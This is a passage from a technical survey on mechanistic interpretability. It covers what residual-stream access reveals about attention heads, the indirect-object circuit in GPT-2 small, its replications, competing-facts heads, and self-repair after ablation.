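Their first theorem is that if a layer's heads all have different *A<sup>h</sup>* and the layer outputs zero for every input of every length, then every *B<sup>h</sup>* is zero. So heads with different query-key products may cancel on some inputs, but not on all. The proof clears the softmax denominators and uses the fact that suitably different exponentials are linearly independent, as Tran, Bui and colleagues explain for their extension of it.

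By the second theorem, two layers that give the same output on every input must have the same *A<sup>h</sup>* and *B<sup>h</sup>*, except perhaps in a different order. This holds if no head is wider than the stream, each head's products have the highest rank its width allows, and no two heads in a layer share a query-key product. Randomly drawn weights meet these conditions with probability one. Trained weights probably do too, but two almost identical heads would differ noticeably only on unusual inputs.

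The order of the heads remains ambiguous, and so does the choice of basis inside each head. For example, doubling a head's queries and halving its keys leaves its attention weights and output unchanged. Neither ambiguity affects any head's attention weights or output, so neither matters for finding out what a head does. The theorem also does not require *H* × *d<sub>h</sub>* ≤ *d*. Even when there are too many heads to separate from a single sum of their outputs, it can still be possible to separate them using the layer's responses to many different inputs.

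Most recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. Tran, Bui and colleagues show that this removes most of the freedom in the query-key basis, because any change of basis must be compatible with the rotations. For a head of width 64, the number of free parameters in that basis falls from 4,096 to 64. Rotary encoding doesn't restrict the value-output basis. Models that add fixed sinusoidal position vectors to the embeddings keep all the original symmetries.

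Even without rotary encoding, most of a layer's parameters are determined. Each head has 4 × *d* × *d<sub>h</sub>* parameters, and the two changes of basis leave 2 × *d<sub>h</sub>*² of them free, a share of *d<sub>h</sub>*/(2*d*). This share is about 4% in GPT-2 small and would be 50% if each layer had one head of width 768. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) likewise argues that splitting attention into heads determines more of the parameters, and puts the meaningful share at about 90% for some networks.

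Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, also leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. Reading the stream directly resolves this ambiguity because it shows which rotation the model uses.

These theorems establish that the heads are determined but give no method for finding them. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple procedure for a layer with one head. When an input has only one position, the head can attend only to that position, so the output shows what that vector contributes. Say one vector gives 2 and another gives 6. If an input with both gives 5, the second must have received an attention weight of (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75, and the difference between the two scores is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Each measurement gives one linear equation in the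 entries of the query-key product. On the order of *d*² inputs suffice, and fewer if the head is narrow. The method tolerates small errors in the outputs, but the permitted error shrinks as the stream gets wider.

Bhattamishra and colleagues show that the parameters of a layer with several heads are not always determined. In their counterexample, every head has the same query-key product, so the heads attend identically and only the sum of what they copy affects the output. For any input, two heads that copy 3*b* and −2*b* are indistinguishable from one that copies *b*. Their proof instead divides *b* into non-negative shares that sum to one, but the algebra is the same. This doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, which assumes that all the query-key products differ. Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that heads confined to mutually orthogonal subspaces are determined up to their order,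 but they leave open whether there is an efficient way to find them.

*Provably learning a multi-head attention layer* (Chen and Li, 2024) studies a related problem in which the learner sees random inputs instead of choosing them. Its algorithm first estimates the sum of the heads' value-output matrices, then uses further examples to narrow down a convex region containing the unknown parameters. For *m* heads, *k* positions and width *d*, it runs in time (*kd*)<sup>O(*m*³)</sup>. With 12 heads, *m*³ is 1,728, so the guarantee is of no practical use for a layer like GPT-2's. The paper also proves that in the worst case the computation required must grow exponentially with the number of heads. But the hard cases in that proof violate the conditions the algorithm needs, so a much faster method may exist for ordinary layers.

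Real models add difficulties that the theorems leave out. Normalisation rescales every state before it reaches the heads, so a researcher can't give them vectors of arbitrary length. If the tool returns only x_post, each measurement also includes an MLP, and Chen and Li list learning an attention layer and MLP together as an open problem. For deep attention networks with softmax, it is an open question whether the parameters are determined at all, according to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026). Hooks at both x_pre and x_mid would avoid that last problem by letting researchers study each attention layer separately.

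Taken to completion, this approach recovers the layer's weights, up to differences that don't affect its behaviour. Bhattamishra and colleagues discuss their results partly as a contribution to research on model stealing, and a developer that shares activations but keeps its weights secret is unlikely to allow the approach. It therefore shows that the heads can in principle be distinguished using only whole residual states, if those states can be chosen freely, but it is of little use to an outside evaluator working with such a developer.

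### Path patching between blocks

Whole-state access does allow path patching without any weights, as long as the sender and receiver are blocks. Let *u* be everything the sending block adds to the stream in the original run, which is its x_post minus its x_pre, and let *ũ* be the same quantity in the counterfactual run. Call the difference Δ = *ũ* − *u*. The researcher runs the original input again and makes two additions: Δ just before the receiving block and −Δ just after it. If *F*(*x*) is what the receiving block adds to the stream when its input is *x*, the state after it is

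$$(x_{\text{pre}} + \Delta) + F(x_{\text{pre}} + \Delta) - \Delta = x_{\text{pre}} + F(x_{\text{pre}} + \Delta)$$

The receiving block's output now reflects the sender's counterfactual output. Later blocks get the sender's original output and the receiver's new one. Blocks between the sender and receiver are unaffected because they run before Δ enters the stream.

This matches the formal definition of path patching. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the example of a network with two layers, *f*<sub>0</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub>, whose output is

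$$f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

They give *f*<sub>1</sub> its own copy of *f*<sub>0</sub>'s output, which can be computed from a counterfactual input *x<sub>c</sub>* while the rest of the network uses *x*. The result is *f*<sub>1</sub>(*f*<sub>0</sub>(*x<sub>c</sub>*) + *x*) + *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) + *x*. The two-addition method gives the same expression when Δ = *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x<sub>c</sub>*) − *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*).

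The method suits a tool that can only add vectors to the residual stream. Both additions are known before the final run starts, so the method takes three runs, one on the counterfactual input and two on the original. The results won't exactly match Wang and colleagues' figures, even after summing their per-head figures by block, because theirs include routes through the MLPs in between.

GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later block, and 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Each receiving head has three inputs (query, key and value), so there are 28,512 head-level routes. Testing pairs of blocks takes far less compute, but each of the 66 results combines 432 head-level routes with all the routes that involve the two blocks' MLPs.

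With a hook at x_mid, the researcher can restrict the receiver to the attention layer by adding Δ at x_pre and subtracting it at x_mid, or to the MLP by adding Δ at x_mid and subtracting it at x_post. The sender can likewise be a single layer, or a single head if the researcher can compute its output.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, used a similar subtraction to test scores they had computed from the weights and an unmodified run. They removed a component's output from the input of every later attention layer, or of every later MLP, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Over 156 removals in Pythia-6.9B, the scores ranked the components within each layer much as the removals did, with rank correlations of 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. They edited the inputs to each layer's normalisation, which residual-only access doesn't expose.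 In Pythia's parallel blocks, an edit to the stream would reach both the attention layer and the MLP, so it couldn't remove the component's output from only one of them.

### Queries, keys and values

The position of a patch gives some further information about how a change reaches the heads. A head's query comes from the destination, the position where the head writes its output, so patching x_pre there changes the query. It also changes the destination's key and value, which matters if the destination attends to itself. Patching x_pre at an earlier source position changes the source's key and value together, but not the destination's query.

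The combined effect of a patch on attention and values can be misleading. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two source positions whose values are 4 and 0, so it outputs 2. A patch at the first position raises that position's attention weight to 0.75 and lowers its value to 2. The output falls to 1.5, even though the head now attends more to the patched position.

| What changes | Head's output | Change |
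|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | – |
| Key only | 0.75 × 4 = 3 | +1 |
| Value only | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | −1 |
| Key and value | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 | −0.5 |

Patching the whole state gives only the last row, where the combined effect is small even though the separate effects of the key and the value are larger. Counterfactual inputs that change only the key or only the value can sometimes separate these two effects.

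In GPT-2 small, choosing a better state can't avoid the problem for a whole layer. The value matrices of the 12 heads have 768 columns in total, the same as the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Unless some of those columns are linearly dependent, any change to the normalised state at a source position alters the values of at least one head. In a gpt-oss layer, the 8 sets of values use only 512 of the stream's 2,880 dimensions, so a change can affect keys without affecting values, but finding such changes requires the weights.

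Sharing also limits what a hook on keys and values could isolate. Each set of keys and values in gpt-oss serves eight query heads, so overwriting one key or value changes the input to all eight. Sun and colleagues had the same problem when they moved single heads' weights from one model to another, and they moved only the query and output weights, which belong to a single head.

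## Finding the indirect object: GPT-2 small by head and by layer

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues analysed it head by head. Others have since repeated parts of the analysis with whole residual-stream states, so we can compare the two kinds of access on individual findings.

The comparison matters most when a model's weights are unavailable, since anyone who has them can recompute the heads from saved states.

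### The circuit of 26 heads

In the example, John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. The right answer is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates. Across 100,000 of them, the logit of the indirect object exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

They then used path patching to work backwards from the output. They number layers and heads from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

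The first receiver was the final state at the last token, "to". Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contributed strongly to the right answer. These heads, called name movers, attend mainly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to. To test the copying, Wang and colleagues passed the state at a name through each head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding matrix. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

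Heads 10.7 and 11.10 push the model's output away from the right answer. These negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty when they are wrong.

Using the name movers' queries as receivers, Wang and colleagues found four more heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which they call S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. These heads attend from the last token to the second "John", and their output makes the name movers attend less to the first "John".

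The S-inhibition heads get their information from heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name is a repeat. Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, which here is "went". This works only if the state at "went" records that the previous word was "John", and two previous-token heads write that information there. The remaining eight heads are backups that take over when the name movers are knocked out.

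The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name (the token signal) and where it first appeared (the position signal). Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in the four heads' outputs from altered sentences. For example, swapping the first mentions of Mary and John reverses the position signal but leaves the token signal unchanged. The table gives the logit difference after each patch.

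| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The formula 2.31*p* + 0.99*t* fits these results with an average error of 7% of the unpatched value. Here *p* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or reversed token signal. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. It seems to come from the duplicate token and induction heads, because patching those heads from sentences with altered positions caused a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads did.

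With every other head knocked out, the circuit's logit difference is 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. But even this head-level account is incomplete. A greedy search found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the model left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart.

### The same task from whole states

The TransformerLens notebook *Exploratory Analysis Demo* reruns a simplified version of the study, starting with whole states. It uses four pairs of sentences, such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary gave". The average logit difference is 3.55.

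The notebook first uses the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the last token's state after each layer, as if the later layers did not exist. This shows that the model can't do the task at all until layer 7, nearly all of the performance comes from attention layer 9, and performance then declines. Subtracting consecutive states gives each layer's direct contribution. Attention layer 9 helps a lot, but attention layers 10 and 11 appear to reduce performance.

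Next, for each of 12 layers and 15 positions, the notebook runs one sentence of a pair and replaces a single residual-stream state, x_pre, with the one from the other sentence. In the early layers, only replacing the state at the second subject has an effect. At layers 7 and 8 the effect moves to the last token, and from then on replacing that token's state restores nearly all of the performance. Only attention can carry information between positions, so the attention in layers 7 and 8 must move it.

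Patching the output of each attention layer, which requires only x_pre and x_mid, supports this. Early attention layers matter at the second mention of the subject, and layers 7 and 8 matter at the last token. Since layers 7 and 8 contribute little to the answer directly, they must act mainly by changing what later layers do.

The MLPs hardly matter when patched one at a time, except for the first, which the notebook treats as an extension of the embedding. Wang and colleagues found similar results when they knocked out single MLPs. But knocking out all the MLPs after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so testing them one at a time understates their importance. Neither experiment requires access to heads.

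The notebook's sentence pairs also imply that layer 9 can copy a different name only if its queries change. The two sentences in a pair are identical up to the second subject, and GPT-2's attention only runs backwards, so the states at all earlier positions are identical too. The names that layer 9 copies are at those positions, so their keys and values are the same in both runs. By layer 9, the relevant difference between the runs is in the last token's own state. The last token can also attend to itself, but its state contains little of the answer at that stage. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion by path patching into the name movers' queries.

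This argument does not work for layers 7 and 8, whose heads read from the second subject. The word there differs between the runs, so both keys and values change. The notebook settled the question by separately replacing the heads' internal attention patterns and value vectors. The heads in layers 7 and 8 depended on their values, while the important heads in earlier and later layers depended on their attention patterns.

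The identical states also make part of the circuit undetectable. The two previous token heads act at the word after the subject's first mention, where the state is the same in both runs, so replacing it changes nothing. Patching heads one by one in the notebook did not reveal them either. Sentences with a different name at the first mention could make this step detectable, with or without access to heads.

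### Twenty-six heads in eleven cells

The smallest unit that whole-state patching can separate is one layer at one token position (a layer-position cell). Wang and colleagues list every head in the circuit, with its class, in their minimality tests. Grouped by the layer and token position where they act, the 26 heads occupy 11 cells.

| Position | Layer | Circuit heads |
|---|---|---|
| Word after first subject | 2 | Previous token: 2.2 |
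| Word after first subject | 4 | Previous token: 4.11 |
| Second subject | 0 | Duplicate token: 0.1, 0.10 |
| Second subject | 3 | Duplicate token: 3.0 |
| Second subject | 5 | Induction: 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Second subject | 6 | Induction: 6.9 |
| Last token | 7 | S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9 |
| Last token | 8 | S-inhibition: 8.6, 8.10 |
| Last token | 9 | Name mover: 9.6, 9.9; backup: 9.0, 9.7 |
| Last token | 10 | Name mover: 10.0; negative: 10.7; backup: 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 |
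| Last token | 11 | Negative: 11.10; backup: 11.2, 11.9 |

Only four of the 11 cells hold a single circuit head (2.2, 3.0, 4.11 and 6.9), but eight hold heads of a single class. The other three cells, at the last token in layers 9 to 11, mix classes and contain half of the circuit's heads.

The classes separate this well partly because a head can't use the output of another head in its own layer. When one step of a circuit depends on another, the two steps must therefore be in different layers. Heads in the same cell can only work in parallel, whether they duplicate each other's work, do different jobs or oppose each other.

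Wang and colleagues' knockouts show how much the separable classes matter. The isolated circuit's logit difference falls from 3.10 to 0.24 without the four S-inhibition heads, 0.60 without the duplicate token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads, and 1.31 without the previous token heads. A researcher with x_pre and x_mid could knock out the cells containing these heads by replacing each attention layer's output at that position with its average. In the full model, this would also remove the other heads in those layers, including 20 in layers 7 and 8. In the isolated circuit, those other heads are already at their averages, so knocking out the cells would be identical to knocking out the chosen heads, but isolating the circuit requires control over individual heads. A circuit made of the 11 whole cells would keep 132 heads at their positions instead of 26.

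### Why one class per cell is not enough

Knowing that a cell matters does not reveal what its heads do, even if they all do the same thing. For example, whole-state patching shows that information about the repeated name arrives at the last token in layers 7 and 8 and later affects the answer. The heads might cause later layers to attend to Mary, to avoid the name John, or to avoid the place where John first appeared. They might also write "Mary" in a form that a later MLP has to decode.

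Better counterfactual sentences can narrow this down. No other class of heads in the circuit shares these cells, so a researcher could patch in the whole attention outputs of layers 7 and 8 from Wang and colleagues' altered sentences. This would probably also show that position matters more than the name, though the numbers would differ because the patch would include the other 20 heads in those layers.

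A similar problem arises at the second "John". Patching layer 3 or layer 6 there would show that each helps to detect the repeat, but not that head 3.0 attends to the first "John" while head 6.9 attends to "went". A researcher could change the state at "went" just before layer 6 and check whether the layer's attention output at the second "John" changes. A change would show that the layer reads from "went", but not how many heads do so or how strongly they attend to it.

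Whole states can be misleading in the mixed cells. Layer 10 appears harmful, although it contains the name mover 10.0. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measured how much of the gap between two runs each head recovered when patched at the last token. Head 10.0 recovered 0.11 of the gap, while head 10.7 scored −0.54. If the effects add, the pair scores −0.43, which doesn't show that head 10.0 is helping.

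A toy model gives a cleaner example. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads and no MLP on a symbolic version of the task, and it learned to solve every case. One head mainly promotes both names. The other mainly promotes the correct name and suppresses the incorrect one. If *c* and *w* are the directions for the correct and incorrect names, the idealised sum is

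$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

The layer's total output points only to the correct name. The simplest explanation, that a single head found that name and copied it, would be wrong. When Adhikari trained a small model with only one head, training did not produce this mechanism. The model could not solve the task and gave each name a probability of about one half.

### Which findings survive

The table compares the main head-level findings with what someone could learn from whole residual-stream states and well-chosen sentences, without the attention layers' weights.

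| Head-level finding | What whole states can show |
|---|---|
| Information about the repeat moves from the second subject to the last token | The same finding, located in layers 7 and 8 |
| Name movers write the answer | Attention layer 9 writes most of it; 10.0 goes unnoticed |
| S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries | Layers 7 and 8 change the queries of later layers |
| The position signal outweighs the token signal | Probably the same for layers 7 and 8 as a whole |
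| Two negative name movers oppose the answer | Layers 10 and 11 lower the logit difference; the number of heads responsible is lost |
| Name movers attend to the indirect object with weight 0.59 | The layer depends on that position; the attention weight is lost |
| Name movers copy whatever name they attend to | Layer 9 promotes whichever name is the indirect object; each head's copy score is lost |
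| S-inhibition heads depend mainly on values, not keys | Lost |

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design sentences that would confuse the model. The model relies on detecting the repeated name, so they made both names appear twice by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. The residual sweep alone could have suggested this test, because it already shows that the model detects the repeat at the second subject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

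### Two replications

Munigety ran both a residual sweep and head patching on GPT-2 small in 2026, but the sweep's results are quite different from the notebook's. In Munigety's sweep, the indirect object's position matters throughout the network, and the last token does not become dominant until layers 10 and 11.

The difference comes from the counterfactual sentences. The notebook changes which name repeats, so its sweep follows that information from the subject's second mention to the last token. Munigety changes the names but keeps their order, so the sweep follows the identity of the indirect object. That information stays at the indirect object's position until the name movers copy it. Patching cannot detect the position signal because it is the same in both of Munigety's sentences.

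The sweep also gives the subject's position a large negative score in the early layers. Munigety takes this as a sign of S-inhibition, but there is a simpler explanation. Suppose the sentence being run mentions Tom and Dan, and the patch replaces the state at one mention of Dan with the state for John. In early layers, this is much like replacing the word itself. The logit difference compares Mary with John, and of those two names, only John is now in the sentence. The model would probably favour John even if it had no S-inhibition heads, so the score is weak evidence of which mechanism produced it.

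By patching heads at the last token, Munigety identified the three name movers and head 10.7. Head 9.9 alone recovered 1.02 of the gap, and its score stayed between 0.96 and 1.07 when Munigety changed the places and objects or rephrased the sentence. These four heads are only part of the known 26-head circuit, though Munigety describes the result as recovering it. The paper also calls 10.7 a backup head, whereas Wang and colleagues class it as a negative name mover.

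Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, applied the notebook's methods to a second model, which they trained from scratch with GPT-2 small's architecture and scrambled token numbers. The scrambling is intended to protect users' text from whoever runs the model. In the residual sweep, information still moved from the second subject to the last token, but the effect was more spread out, and layers 9 to 11 continued to change it.

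The findings about heads were less stable. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 no longer had a clear positive effect when Florencio and Barton patched them in the new model. Yet in their section on direct contributions, they write that the same heads dominate in both models, which is hard to reconcile with the patching results.

The scrambling probably explains little of the difference, because renumbering tokens only reorders the rows of the embedding matrix, which start out random. The comparison is therefore between two separately trained models, one trained on OpenAI's web data and the other on 10 billion tokens of educational text. Heads in a layer are interchangeable at the start of training, so there is no reason for a new model's name movers to end up as heads 6 and 9. The order of the steps across layers is constrained, because a model has to detect the repeated name before it can use that information.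 A map of layers and positions may therefore carry over to another model better than a list of head numbers.

### The same heads in a different task

Some of these heads also matter when a prompt contradicts a fact. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favoured the false answer in the prompt 96% of the time. They measured how much each layer and head contributed to the logit difference (false answer minus true answer).

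In their reproduction study, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found the largest attention contributions, about 1.3, in layers 7 and 9. The largest MLP contribution was about 0.7. Anyone with whole residual-stream states and the unembedding matrix could compute these figures, but dividing them among heads requires more access. Ortu and colleagues found that heads 7.2 and 7.10 account for 75% of layer 7's contribution, and heads 9.6 and 9.9 for 65% of layer 9's.

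At the level of layers, the indirect-object and competing-facts tasks both seem to use layers 7 and 9. In layer 9, the same two heads account for most of the layer's contribution in both tasks. In layer 7, the indirect-object circuit uses heads 7.3 and 7.9, while the competing-facts task relies on 7.2 and 7.10. Whole residual-stream states give one clue that layer 7's role differs, because it adds to the answer directly in the competing-facts task but acts mostly through later layers in the indirect-object task. They can't show that layer 9's contributions come from the same heads.

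The negative name movers reappear too. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 provide 33% and 37% of all the negative contributions in the network, which in this task favour the true answer. Ortu and colleagues first noticed the effect in their layer analysis, where the last attention layer contributes about −0.8, and suggested that the model might be bringing in the true answer there. Their head analysis indicated instead that both heads attend to the false answer and lower its logit, and do little to promote the true one.

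Whole residual-stream states could have shown part of this. Lowering the logit of "Google" and raising the logit of "Apple" change the logit difference in the same direction, but measuring the two logits separately would show which one a layer did.

The head-level finding also let Ortu and colleagues intervene precisely. When they multiplied the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false answer by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. Amplifying all of attention layer 10 would be a poor substitute, because heads 10.0 and 10.10 strongly promote the false answer.

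Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement. More than half concerned cars or computers, and many of those included the answer in the product's name, as in "Honda Aviator". With better filtering, the intervention still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%, but false answers remained more common in most subject areas, and the most important heads varied somewhat with the subject. Rewriting the second sentence as a question also raised the share of true answers to about 50%, without intervening on any head.

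Attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and larger model, were much less specialised. One head, 27.20, stood out for promoting the false answer. Disabling it, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to about 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether the effect was spread over more heads or the logit lens had missed the important ones. If it is spread over more heads, studying whole layers would lose less detail in Llama than in GPT-2 small, because fewer heads would have a clear role of their own.

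## Backup heads and self-repair after ablation

Wang and colleagues ablated (knocked out) all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once. These heads normally write most of the answer in the indirect-object task, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed their output and compensated for most of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It complicates ablation studies because removing an important component may do little damage.

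### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching after the knockout and picked out eight heads with large direct effects and no other role in the circuit, which they called backup name movers. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) act much like name movers even in the intact model. Of the others, 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names, 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second. After the knockout, both negative name movers lowered the right answer less than before, and 10.7 began to raise it.

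The knockout can't have changed the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7, because they take the same input as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and run before 10.0. Their measured effects could change only through later MLPs or the final normalisation. Or they may have been among the strongest heads left after the knockout.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Copy Suppression* why head 10.7 changes. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", 10.7 suppresses it less. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task. The backup heads work differently, because the name movers' output makes them attend less to the name being copied. When that output is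 missing, they attend to the name more.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same takeover by backup heads on its own set of sentences. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 rise in the backup heads' contribution, perhaps because other components compensated in turn.

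### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair when they removed whole attention layers. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on another prompt. They repeated this with 15 replacements because single ones gave noisy results. They measured the logit of the model's original top prediction relative to the average logit.

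Removing a layer takes away its direct effect and may also disrupt later layers, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top prediction, also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues added up these changes in direct effect (DE) to get the compensatory effect:

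$$CE = \sum_{\text{later layers } l} \left(DE_l^{\text{ablated}} - DE_l^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs, while attention contributed more after removals at earlier layers.

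Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, cannot be the general explanation for self-repair, because the Chinchilla model shows self-repair and was trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the cause.

### Measuring compensation from residual states

A researcher with residual-only access could repeat most of this experiment, because it never separates the heads in a layer. Removing an attention layer's output while leaving its MLP in place requires writing to x_mid. Let δ be the change written there at the last token, and Δ the resulting change in the final residual state. Everything that later layers did differently at that position adds up to Δ − δ, so the total compensation is

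$$CE = \frac{(\Delta - \delta)\,G\,W_U}{\sigma}$$

Here *σ* is the final normalisation's scale in the intact run. If δ alone would lower the logit by 2 and Δ lowers it by 0.6, later layers have restored 1.4, or 70%. This total can be calculated without intermediate readings, but they show where the compensation happens.

| Measurement | Residual states required |
|---|---|
| Remove one attention layer | Write x_mid |
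| Remove one whole block | Write x_post |
| Total compensation | Read the final state |
| Compensation by each later block | Read x_post after every block |
| Attention's share and the MLP's share | Read x_mid as well |
| Each head's share | Residual states alone are not enough |

The calculation uses the unembedding matrix, but a researcher without it can still measure a layer's direct effect by subtracting the layer's output *c* from the final state *z* and reading the new logits. Chinchilla's normalisation divides the state by a scale σ that depends only on that state, so multiplying the new logits by σ(*z* − *c*)/σ(*z*) restores the original scale. The direct effect is the original logits minus these rescaled logits.

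If a tool can write only between blocks, the closest alternative is to set a block's x_post equal to its x_pre. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) does this on a Qwen model. The method removes the block's MLP along with its attention layer, so it also removes any compensation the MLP would have provided.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and self-repair might have been an artefact of it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed one head at a time, on ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They measured

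$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

where both changes refer to the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models.

Some self-repair happens without any other component changing its output. The final normalisation divides by the size of the residual state, and removing a head usually makes that state smaller, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the divisor before removal is 1.02 times the divisor afterwards. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so normalisation alone makes up for more than half of the head's contribution.

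On average, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as only a rough guide because they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100%. Later heads and MLPs supplied the rest of the repair. A few MLP neurons often accounted for much of it, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the examined tokens.

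Self-repair also varied widely from token to token. Removing the same head sometimes worsened the prediction by the head's full contribution, sometimes left it unchanged and sometimes improved it. An average over many prompts can therefore describe few of them well, whether a researcher removes heads or layers. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism could explain all this.

### Revisions since 2024

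Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one mechanism explains most self-repair. In their account, backup components respond to an earlier component's signal all the time, not only after damage, and their contribution rises steadily as that signal weakens.

To test this, they had four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried about half of the verdict. They set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart, and measured how much later units contributed. Most contributions fitted a straight line:

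$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here λ is 1 at the neuron's original value and −1 at its value for the opposite statement. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the same law, all with negative slopes.

Ahmad and colleagues describe self-repair as heads that already opposed the answer coming to oppose it less. This description fits the negative name movers better than the backup heads, whose combined contribution was already positive in Gong and colleagues' intact model. A head can have a negative slope, contributing more as the signal weakens, without having opposed the answer in the intact model.

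The effect of knocking out a neuron depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. Let λ = 1 stand for the neuron's original value on a statement, λ = 0 for the average of the two values, and λ = −1 for its value on the counterpart. Replacing either value with the average, 4, removes the difference. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and goes past the counterpart's value, but λ = 2 on the false statement, which strengthens the original signal.

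Gong and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited, much less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. The difference may come from the intervention, because swapping in a value from another statement does not necessarily shrink the residual state. The backup heads stood out more clearly when Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed.

The amount of compensation also depends on the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed enough name-copying heads from each of six Pythia models to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it and ended up slightly above its original score, while the 12-billion-parameter model lost about 0.38 logits. The smaller model had about 1.1 logits of suppression to release, compared with 0.2 in the larger one.

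Some of this difference shows up in whole residual states. Under the logit lens, the preference for the right name peaks before the output and then falls in the four smaller models, but peaks at the output in the two largest. A peak before the output suggests that later layers suppress the answer, though Gupta and colleagues have only correlational evidence for the link.

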